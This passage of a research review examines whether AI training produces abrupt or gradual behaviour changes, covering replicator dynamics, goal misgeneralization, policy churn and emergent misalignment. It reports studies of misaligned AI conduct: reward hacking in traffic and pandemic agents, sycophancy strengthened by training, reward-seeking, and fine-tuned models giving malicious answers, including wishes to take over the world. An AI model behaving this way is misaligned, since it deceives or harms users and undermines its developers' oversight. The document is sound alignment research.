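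*Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) reports a negative result from a sweep of this kind. The researchers trained networks to reconstruct images of flames and changed the weight of one term in the training loss halfway through. These networks reached the same end point as networks trained with the final weight throughout.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in the language model Mistral-7B. He used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and varied β, which scales the preference term. After 200 training steps at β = 0.01, five models favoured the correct answers to three logic questions by an average log-probability margin of 0.29. After 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01, the average was −0.12. But the second group had twice as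 much training, which could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would train the first group for 400 steps.

Pollanen also found that the margin changed sign several times as β rose from 0.006 to 0.015, ranging from −0.23 to 0.16. Repeat runs at 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13. At β = 0.01, the run in this sweep had a margin of 0.04, while the average at the same setting in the hysteresis test was 0.29. Much of the apparent transition could therefore be noise.

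### What each mechanism predicts

The table assumes little noise. The column for ties describes a model that always picks its likeliest output.

| Test | Tie | Feedback with two stable states | Steep slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds near the threshold | Pass smoothly through zero | Leap | Change fast but continuously |
| Finer grid | Output still switches completely | Leap stays the same size | Largest change eventually shrinks |
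| Repeated training runs | One cluster of log-odds | Two clusters over a range of settings | One cluster of log-odds |
| Sweep up and down | Same threshold both ways | Different thresholds | Same curve both ways |

With a tie in the training reward, the log-odds can differ greatly between models trained on opposite sides of the tie, and runs exactly at the tie may split into two groups. Runs trained at the same point away from the tie should agree if training has gone on long enough, whereas feedback can split runs anywhere between its two thresholds.

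Mixture-of-experts networks, which send each token to a few of many specialised parts, would be a good place to look for feedback. In *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026), two stable states appear if the router reinforces its own choices faster than regularisation evens them out. The preferred part should then switch at a different point when a control parameter is rising than when it is falling.

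Real systems may show signs of both a jump and a steep slope. Ben Messaoud, Katzarova and López (2015), in *Basic Properties of the p38 Signaling Pathway in Response to Hyperosmotic Shock*, found that a stress signal in frog egg cells responded steeply and in two clusters, but with little hysteresis. A developer who finds two clusters should still test whether the change reverses.

### When the difference matters

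The mechanism affects what a developer can do about an unwanted change. On a steep slope, the developer can get intermediate behaviour by taking small enough steps, and can undo the change with a small step back. If the change happens at a tie between two drives, a small step back also undoes it, but no setting produces an intermediate response rate on a given prompt unless the model samples its outputs at random. If feedback is involved, a small step back may not undo the change.

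Smaller steps help only if the developer can control the balance precisely enough. In the example with a temperature of 0.001, random differences between training runs might have the same effect as changing w by 0.01, enough to cross almost the whole slope. No choice of w would then reliably produce a model that complies half the time. Two models trained with the same settings could behave in opposite ways, which makes this slope as dangerous as a jump.

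## Abrupt policy changes in reinforcement learning

When two actions tie in reward, the slightest change in the reward can switch the best policy from one to the other. Real training runs end before they reach the best policy, and near a tie the reward hardly distinguishes the two actions, so learning is slow. Suppose a model uses one of two strategies. Let p be the share of responses that use the first, and let Δ be its advantage in expected reward. In the simplest model of learning, p changes at the rate

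dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ.

This is the two-strategy case of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population. Each type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the type's fitness exceeds the average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that several reinforcement learning rules reduce to the same equation when their steps are very small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation for language models, with added terms for random noise and for the effect that reinforcing one response has on others.

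### How limited training blurs the jump

*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows, by dividing the replicator equation by a strategy's probability, that the logarithm of that probability grows at a rate equal to the strategy's excess fitness. With two strategies whose fitness differs by a constant Δ, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) therefore change at the rate Δ. The log-odds are −4.6 when p is 1% and 4.6 when p is 99%, so moving between the two takes about 9.2/|Δ| units of time. The fitter strategy eventually wins, but takes longer when the difference in fitness is small.

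In the earlier example of a borderline request, complying beats refusing by Δ = 1.6w − 0.7, where w is the weight on helpfulness. At w = 0.5 the advantage is 0.1, and the probability of complying takes 92 units to rise from 1% to 99%. At w = 0.44 the advantage is 0.004, and the same rise takes about 2,300 units. Although the best policy at w = 0.44 always complies, a model that started from 1% and stopped training after 1,000 units would comply 36% of the time.

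The next table shows how the length of training affects the threshold if the model initially complies 1% of the time.

| Training time | Rise in w that takes compliance from 10% to 90% | w at which compliance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.027 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | 0.0027 | 0.440 |
| 10,000 | 0.00027 | 0.438 |

Stopping training after time T gives the same policy as training to completion with a KL penalty of strength 1/T. Longer training, like a weaker penalty, makes the slope steeper and brings the threshold closer to the tie at 0.4375. Training for ten times as long with the same setup could therefore make the model much more sensitive to small differences in reward.

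Real training can be slower or faster than this. In the formula that Reflection fitted to its Beam model, the log-odds move more slowly when a behaviour is rare. If we match the two formulas at p = 50%, Beam's takes about six times as long to go from 1% to 99%. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for training language models, can remove the delay near the tie. It compares several responses to the same prompt, and its original version divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If the responses differ only in strategy, an advantage of 0.001 then has the same effect as an advantage of 1. Usually, though, the rewards also vary for other reasons. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, an advantage of 0.001 becomes only about 0.003 after the division, and chance may well decide which strategy gets ahead.

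### Thresholds in capability

The best-known early report of abrupt policy changes in reinforcement learning is *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt. They trained agents in four simulated environments: controlling some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment they wrote a true reward, which described what a designer would want, and at least one flawed proxy reward for training. Four of the nine proxies had the right terms with the wrong weights; for example, one traffic reward penalised lane changes too lightly. Most of the others replaced or left out something the designer cared about.

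In one traffic task, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their own cars on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic go faster. Average speed rose, but so did average commuting time, because cars were stuck on the slip road. In the pandemic task, the proxy ignored political cost. The larger agent imposed restrictions early, while few people were in intensive care, which was good for health and the economy but would have been unpopular.

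For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases, Pan and colleagues found a threshold at which the agent's behaviour changed in kind and the true reward fell sharply. They called these changes phase transitions. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights produced such a fall.

The control parameter in these experiments was capability, which the team varied through network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The proxy stayed the same within each comparison, so the results don't show what happens when a developer slightly changes a reward weight. Blocking the slip road may always have earned the highest proxy reward, and perhaps only the larger networks found it, much as only a fast enough agent can cross the treadmill in Ingebrand and colleagues' example. A comparison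 of a few network sizes also can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change. The results are still worrying for developers, because good behaviour in a series of smaller agents didn't guarantee good behaviour in the next size up.

These agents were reward hacking, which doesn't require a drive towards reward itself. A traffic controller can block a slip road without any concept of reward. Meinke (2026) notes in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a reward-seeking model can also behave well, for instance when it decides not to cheat on a test because it expects the grader to notice.

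### Why training moves from simple to complex policies

As an agent becomes more capable during a single run, its behaviour can stay much the same for a long time and then change quickly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) explains this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. Regret is how far a policy's expected return falls short of the best possible. Complexity is measured by a geometric quantity called the local learning coefficient, λ. A policy has a low λ if a relatively large region of the network's possible weights produces nearly the same regret. Such a policy is simple in that its weights don't have to be set very precisely.

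Their theory replaces ordinary training with an idealised form of Bayesian learning. The learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights. After it has seen n trajectories, or episodes of experience, it multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−nGₙ), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from those trajectories. To find the total probability of a region of similar policies, we add up the probability of all the weights in it, so larger regions have an advantage. Elliott and colleagues prove that for large n, minus the logarithm of this total is approximately

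F = nG + λ log n,

up to a constant that is the same for every region. The learner favours the region with the lowest F. The regret term grows in proportion to n, and the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy can therefore win at first despite its higher regret, but a more complex policy with lower regret wins eventually.

Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.10 and a complexity of 5, while a complex one has a regret of 0.05 and a complexity of 20.

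| n | F for the simple policy | F for the complex policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 135 | 188 |
| 2,326 | 271 | 271 |
| 5,000 | 543 | 420 |

The two policies are equally probable when n/log n equals the difference in complexity divided by the difference in regret. Here that ratio is 15/0.05 = 300, so n ≈ 2,326 trajectories. Elliott and colleagues call such a switch between policies a Bayesian phase transition. In this example, the complex policy's share of the probability rises steeply, from 10% at about 2,275 trajectories to 90% at about 2,376.

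The balance is also sensitive to the reward. If a developer stopped at 2,326 trajectories, widening the gap in regret from 0.050 to 0.051 would raise the complex policy's share from about 50% to 91%. With 1,000 trajectories, the simple policy would remain overwhelmingly favoured after the same change. The formula leaves out smaller terms that depend on the starting distribution and can shift the threshold, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

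To test the theory, the team trained a 15-layer convolutional network to move a mouse to a piece of cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. They varied the discount factor and the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese.

In a typical run with 60% random placement and a discount factor of 0.98, the mouse passed through three phases. It first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then took a direct route to the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed roughly level within each phase and fell quickly between phases. Across 25 runs with these settings, estimated complexity averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

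If the developer had stopped the run in the second phase, the mouse would have seemed to have the corner as its goal. Elliott and colleagues describe this as a possible origin of goal misgeneralization. The intended policy earned more reward, but the network was still using a simpler one. A small change in the length of training can therefore change which goal an agent appears to pursue.

The middle phase didn't always appear. With 60% or 70% random placement and a discount factor of 0.99, the mouse went directly from the first phase to the third. At 70% and 0.98, only some runs skipped the middle phase, although the runs differed only in their random seed. Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for their 25 complexity measurements because those settings produced the most runs with two transitions.

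The experiment supports the theory's qualitative predictions that regret would fall in steps and complexity would rise at each step, but it didn't test the formula for when a switch should occur. Many explanations of learning would also predict that crude policies appear before detailed ones, although they might not predict that this particular measure of complexity would rise. The proof doesn't describe training by gradient descent, and how closely the two correspond is an open question. It also requires an extra condition, which doesn't automatically hold, for policies that are good locally but not the best overall, including the corner-seeking policies that matter most here.

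### How much data it takes to separate two goals

Corner-seeking persists because, in many episodes, going to the corner also gets the agent to the cheese. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how many exceptions an agent needs to see. They call a training level "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy goal could do badly on it, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner.

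With perfect training, the agent would switch to going to the cheese as soon as the share of distinguishing levels rose above zero, because only that policy is best on all levels. Real training gets only close to the best score. If returns range from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best score can't be relied on to rule that agent out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which shows that misgeneralization is possible below a certain share of distinguishing levels, but not that it will happen.

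They then trained agents in three grid worlds, with distinguishing levels making up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the training levels. They tested each agent only on distinguishing levels. The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
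| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents performed well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on levels where it differed from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in a related platform game, but they didn't test smaller shares above zero. The required share evidently depends on the task, so none of these figures can safely be applied to a different task.

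The replicator equation offers a partial explanation. If going to the cheese is better than going to the dish only on distinguishing levels, its average advantage Δ is proportional to the share of those levels in training. Cutting the share from 10% to 1% should then make learning ten times slower, and ten times as much training should make up for it. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for substantially longer in the dish environment, robustness increased only slightly. Perhaps an agent that has settled on the dish rarely reaches the cheese when it is elsewhere, so training has few successes to reinforce.

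The evidence doesn't show a step at these thresholds. The shares were spread over several orders of magnitude, and the main results average the returns of several runs, so a steep slope would look much the same as a step. A map of one run per setting in the corner environment suggests a more gradual change. As the share rose, the mouse found the cheese in a larger part of the maze. If one drive had taken over from another, we would expect the mouse to start finding the cheese nearly everywhere at once. Each position may still have had its own sharp threshold, which averaging over positions would hide.

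Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested minimax regret training as a way to lower the required share. This method chooses levels where the agent's regret is highest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the method shows it more of those levels. They proved that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way performs almost as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels.

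In practice, the methods had to find distinguishing levels before they could repeat them. In the corner environment, every minimax-regret method tested worked with a share of 1%, while domain randomization needed 10%. The most advanced method edited existing levels and was given the exact best score for each. It was very robust in all three environments at every nonzero share tested. When it had to estimate the best scores, the same method did worse than domain randomization in the keys environment, because the estimates were a poor guide to which levels were informative. Developers don't usually know the best possible score on a realistic task, so this failure may be more relevant to current practice than the success.

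### Which traits spread

Training can strengthen a behaviour that nobody chose to reward, simply because the behaviour accompanies success. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that response. If s is a fixed property of the text, the average level T of the trait changes by

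ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The trait spreads if training tends to favour responses that show it. When each response either has the trait or lacks it, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average ω of responses with the trait and the average ω of responses without it. This has the same form as the replicator equation, except that the trait itself doesn't have to earn any reward.

Soubki and colleagues trained a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on each action's quality, and a trait of the actions was only correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward function was the same in every run. A small change that flips the sign of the correlation can therefore reverse the direction in which a trait develops.

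They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included an answer suggested by another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the suggestions were correct. They then tested the models with wrong suggestions. After 100 updates of 16 questions each, models trained with at least half of the suggestions correct followed almost every wrong one. The Price equation closely tracked the change, but it needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it explains changes more than it forecasts them.

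This result probably reflects a point where always following suggestions and working out the answer score equally well. If the model's arithmetic is right 40% of the time, following suggestions scores higher when more than 40% of them are correct. That point moves as the model's arithmetic improves, and the model could also follow suggestions only when it is unsure. The experiment used just five levels of accuracy, so it can't show how abruptly sycophancy appears between them, but it does show how rewarding correct answers could strengthen a drive to agree.

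*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) aims to measure the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that more varied training, with total compute held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, since almost every training environment has a reward.

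A simplified calculation shows why the variety of training environments could matter. Suppose a run of 1,000 units is divided equally among N environments. A local trick gains 0.1 in log-odds per unit, but only from training in its own environment. A general strategy gains 0.01 per unit from every environment. Over the run, the general strategy gains 10 whatever N is, while each trick gains 100/N. If both start equally likely, the general strategy ends up more likely than the trick only when there are more than ten environments. Going from nine environments to eleven raises the general strategy's probability from about 25% to 71%. With ten times as much training, the same change would raise it from almost 0% to almost 100%.

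The calculation assumes that a gain in one environment carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL* drops that assumption and lets the model's skill at each strategy improve with practice. In its simulations, reward-seeking still becomes more common as environments are added, provided it gives the model an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. It can also become dominant from a weak start if the model gets better at it quickly. The simulations assume, unrealistically, that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the model when it does think about reward. A reader objected that the simulations also ignore how much training a skill takes, which might favour one general method over many local ones, or might count against reward-seeking if it depends on the local skills anyway.

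Evidence from actual training is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more responsive to graders during training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. OpenAI's training was probably larger and more varied, which would fit the prediction. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test it. A better test would start from one model, hold the amount of training fixed and vary only the number of environments.

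### Policy churn

In some reinforcement learning systems, a single update can change many of the agent's choices. Tom Schaul and colleagues at DeepMind described this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), which studied agents that estimate the value of every action and usually take the highest-valued one. In a typical setup on Atari games, one update changed the highest-valued action in roughly a tenth of the situations they checked.

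When two actions have nearly equal estimated values, a small update can reverse the agent's choice between them. The update can come from a different situation, because a neural network uses the same weights everywhere, so learning from one screen of a game shifts the estimates for others. Schaul and colleagues found this churn with different algorithms and games, and the explanations their tests did not rule out all involved deep learning. Many of the reversals probably did little harm to the agent's performance, since the actions were close in value. They may even help the agent explore. Agents of this kind usually take some actions at random to discover better ones, and the team found that this deliberate randomness mattered much less than expected.

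Churn can also compound, because a change in estimated values changes the policy, and the new policy then changes the values that the network learns next. Hongyao Tang and Glen Berseth (2024) point this out in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*. They reduced the problem by penalising changes to the network's outputs for situations outside the current training batch. Tang and other colleagues later linked churn to a network's gradual loss of the ability to learn new tasks.

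Language models run at temperature zero could show similar reversals, which complicates any test of a small change in reward. If a developer retrains a model with a new reward weight and its top choice changes on 5% of prompts, the new weight may not be responsible. Training the model for a few more updates at the old weight would show how many choices change without the new one.

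## Thresholds in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on one subject can shift the balance between a model's drives on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including some answers that expressed a wish to take over the world. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein point out that its frequency depends on the questions. About 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen to show the effect, but only 6% were on 48 preregistered questions. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it in both training runs.

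Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, propose that pretraining teaches a model many competing characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens those likely to give it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many separate features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that is active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that bad fine-tuning of four open models strengthened features linked to deception and manipulation, and weakened features linked to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

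### Abrupt and gradual change during training

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp turn in the direction of learning partway through fine-tuning, which they linked to a transition in behaviour. They used a rank-1 adapter, a small trainable addition that changes one weight matrix by the product of two vectors. Everything the model learns is in those two vectors, so researchers can follow their direction through training. To measure turning at each step, the team drew lines from the vector's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of the angle between these lines is −1 if the vector is moving straight ahead and +1 if it doubles back.

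Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce the link. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and saw a spike in the cosine near step 200, but the rate of misaligned answers did not follow it. In later rounds of training, the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. This is weaker evidence than a clean failure to replicate, because they measured the spike in a run with a rank-1 adapter and the misalignment rates in a run with a larger one.

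Schreiber and Goldstein found a sharp change in behaviour. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, misalignment stayed near zero for the first 8 of 40 training steps and then rose steeply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the task of writing insecure code, so stopping there would have avoided most of the misalignment with little loss in task learning. The onset varied between runs. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint with no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another. A larger test might have detected misalignment earlier.

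A rise like the one in DeepSeek-V3.1 doesn't require a threshold. Suppose every training step adds 0.2 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer, starting from −7. The rate is then 0.09% at the start, 0.7% after 10 steps, 5% after 20, 27% after 30 and 73% after 40. A graph of the rate looks flat at first and steep later, even though the log-odds rise steadily. Huang, Chen and Dong derive this pattern for fine-tuning in general in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026). If p is the probability of a misaligned response, each update changes p in proportion to p(1 − p), as in the replicator equation. They assume that the influence of training examples on one another stays roughly constant.

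Whether a shift looks abrupt can also depend on the horizontal axis. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) plotted alignment scores against the loss on the training data instead of the number of steps. In most cases misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. In some runs the loss fell very quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment could follow the loss smoothly and still look abrupt when plotted against steps. Findings of abrupt and gradual shifts may therefore be compatible.

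### Locating a transition in what the model writes

In *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (2025), Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch looked for the transition in the model's outputs. They built on a method from *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* (2024), by Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues.

1. Save checkpoints during training and sample responses from each one.
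2. Pick a point between two checkpoints. Pool the responses from a few checkpoints before it and from the same number after it.
3. For each response, use the models' own token probabilities to calculate the probability P that it came from the side it really came from. The average of 2P − 1 is the dissimilarity. It is 0 if the two sides write identically and 1 if every response reveals its side.
4. Repeat this for every point along the run. A local peak in the dissimilarity marks a candidate transition.

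The peak shows when the outputs changed fastest, but not what changed. Physicists describe what changes with an order parameter, a quantity that differs between two phases, such as the density of water as it boils. Arnold and Lörch wrote order parameters in plain English, such as whether a response is aligned or how wordy it is, and had a language model judge the responses. Recalculating the dissimilarity from these judgements alone and dividing it by the total gives the share of the change each behaviour accounts for.

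According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change and degraded last, after the changes in style and persona had peaked. Arnold and Lörch also found that the behavioural transition came after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the weights to change at each step. A developer who watched only the gradient norm would therefore place the transition too early.

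A serious rise in misalignment can account for only a small share of the total dissimilarity. If the rate of misaligned answers rose from 2% to 22%, the dissimilarity based on alignment would be about 0.09. If the style also changed so much that every response revealed which side of the transition it came from, the total would be 1, and alignment would account for just 9% of it. Peaks can also have mundane causes. When Arnold and colleagues prompted Pythia models with a bare number, the outputs changed sharply between the prompts 2020 and 2021, probably because the models' tokenizer splits numbers from 2021 upwards into two pieces.

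A peak doesn't prove there was a jump either, since every smooth curve has a steepest point. A finer grid can again help to tell a jump from a steep slope. If the output changes smoothly, the dissimilarity between neighbouring settings shrinks with the square of the distance between them, so halving the spacing should cut it to about a quarter, whereas at a jump it would stay the same. Checkpoints can't be less than one update apart, but a developer could make each update smaller.

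Comparing behaviours also requires a common scale. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides the rise in each behaviour's rate by the largest possible rise, so a rise from 2% to 22% and a rise from 50% to 60% both count as about 0.2. In log-odds, the first rise is 2.6 and the second is 0.4. Which behaviour seems to have changed most can therefore depend on the scale.

### The share of bad data

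Developers rarely train on bad examples alone, so it is more practical to ask how much bad data a mixture can contain. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect responses from the same field. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, then tested the models with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text.

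| Study | Bad examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Mild misalignment at a share of 75% |
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Misalignment at 25% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, no coding prompt | Insecure code | Under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers at every share up to 90% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, coding prompt | Insecure code | 22% of GPT-4o's answers at a share of 20%, and 25% at 90% |
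| *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* | Harmful image tasks | Misalignment score of 39 at 10%, and 71 at 100% |

No single percentage of bad examples is safe, because the threshold depends on the subject and, in Dubiński and colleagues' experiment, on the test prompt. When the bad examples have a different kind of prompt from the good ones, the model can probably learn to behave badly only in response to that kind of prompt. It has no such cue when the prompts are similar.

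The thresholds Wang and colleagues found probably also depend on how responses were graded. The misalignment score counts only responses that pass a cut-off, so it can hide a gradual internal change. When 5% of the examples were bad, the score was still 0%, but the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, which made it an earlier warning for a developer than the score.

Ordinary fine-tuning also has a built-in reason to respond gradually. It trains the model to imitate its examples, whereas reinforcement learning trains it to find the highest-scoring action. Take the simplest case of Huang and colleagues' equation, in which every prompt has one good and one bad response. If s is the share of bad examples, the probability p of the bad response changes at the rate

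dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(s − p).

A model trained by imitation settles at p = s, where p is the share of its responses that are bad and s is the share of its training data that is bad. Raising s from 49% to 51% raises p by the same two points. In the replicator equation for reward training, bad responses have a fixed advantage Δ over good ones, so p goes to 1 if Δ is positive and to 0 if Δ is negative. A small change in the training data can therefore reverse the outcome under reward if it changes the sign of Δ. Under imitation, this can happen only if the model is run at temperature zero, where it always gives its most likely response.

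This argument covers only prompts like those in training. The training examples don't determine how a model trained on code should answer a question about world politics, so a threshold is still possible there. Dubiński and colleagues found signs of one. With the coding prompt, misalignment averaged over all questions rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it appeared abruptly above a certain share. On others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. The peaks are hard to explain as a contest between two drives, because in such a contest more insecure code should never make misalignment rarer.

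Most of the steps between the shares tested in these experiments are large. A routine edit, such as Xu's removal of about 200 prompts, may change a mixture by much less, and the experiments provide little evidence about the effects of such small changes.

### Undoing the change

A little good data often seems to be enough to bring a model back from bad fine-tuning, which should not happen if the bad fine-tuning had moved it into a second stable state. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although some behaviours in a broader test had not fully recovered after 180 steps.

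The imitation equation shows why undoing the training can be much faster. Suppose a model starts with a probability p = 50% of giving a bad response, and training only on bad examples for 100 units of time raises p to 99.5%. If the developer then switches to good examples, p returns to 50% in about 3 units. Making the bad training ten times as long raises the return time to only about 4 units, because a model that nearly always gives the bad response learns little from more examples of it. Huang and colleagues saw much the same in small open models, which quickly returned to their starting behaviour however long the first stage had lasted.

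Part of the effect may be an artefact of answer length. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 good examples could realign their model, and that it then resisted a second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the second round. Reversal may also depend on what else the bad training damaged. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), further training on one skill reduced the misalignment caused by two bad datasets that had weakened that skill, but not by a third that had improved it.

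A realigned model can still differ from one that was never misaligned. After training on 10,000 examples of good chat, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the coding prompt, however, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. Huang and colleagues found that realigned models became misaligned faster when retrained on the bad data if they had originally trained on it for longer. They compared models that had similar scores before this retraining. The match was loose for scores near zero, because rates of 0.01% and 0.5% look alike in a small test but differ by almost 4 in log-odds.

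These results show that training history matters, but that alone doesn't establish hysteresis. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), repeated rounds of misalignment and realignment did not follow the same path in reverse, even when both used the same dataset with the preferences swapped. Each round changed the model less than the one before, and its safety score stabilized. This looks more like a model becoming harder to change than one switching between two stable states. All these experiments alternate between very different datasets, and none raises and lowers the share of bad data in small steps.

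### Interpolating between trained models

Developers can also change a model's weights without training it again. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned copies of one model on different rewards and then averaged their weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two copies, and λ is the control parameter. In one experiment, two copies of LLaMA-7b learned to summarise news, one with a reward model for completeness and the other with a reward model for factual accuracy. As λ went from 0 to 1, the summaries moved along a smooth curve from one strength to the other. The blends did better than a straight-line compromise between the two copies. They roughly matched models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards, while requiring much less computation.

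Later work mostly agrees. In *MI-Distillation* (2026), which blended a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model, the reasoning changed progressively with λ, and neighbouring values gave similar text. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes blends of chat models with their base models. As the share of base weights grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat.

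This continuity is expected because a standard network's output probabilities change continuously with its parameters at any temperature above zero. Behavior is not guaranteed to change continuously with a reward weight, because the developer trains a new model and training may lead to a different policy. Rame and colleagues cite this sensitivity as one reason reweighting rewards requires so many separate models.

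Compliance can still change steeply with λ. Suppose one copy complies with a borderline request 1% of the time and the other 99%, and the log-odds of complying change linearly with λ. Compliance then rises from 10% to 90% as λ goes from 0.26 to 0.74. If the two copies' log-odds were ten times as extreme, this rise would occur between about 0.48 and 0.52, and testing λ in steps of 0.1 would show a sudden jump. Rame and colleagues measured average rewards over many prompts, which could hide such jumps on individual prompts.

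The blends must also work as models. Rame and colleagues attribute the blends' success to the shared pretrained starting point, which keeps the copies' weights close together. Averaging networks trained separately from scratch generally fails. Even with a shared start, the curve may bend. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) describes a knee in the curve for blends of an object detector and its fine-tuned version. The paper's conjecture is that the knee lies where some of the pretrained model's internal statistics stop fitting the blended network.

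The most direct comparison would use an aligned model and its emergently misaligned descendant. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) notes that researchers studying emergent misalignment have paid much less attention to merging weights than to steering, although developers merge deployed models more often than they steer them. Researchers could blend the two models, increasing the misaligned model's share, λ, in small steps, and measure the log-odds of a misaligned answer to each question. Unlike safety tests that move the weights at random, this would move them in a chosen direction. If the log-odds rose evenly with λ but suddenly during training, the abruptness would come from the path that training took. If they also rose suddenly with λ, the network itself would be highly sensitive somewhere between the two models, and a developer could cross that region by merging or by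 further training.

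## How behaviour changes with steering strength

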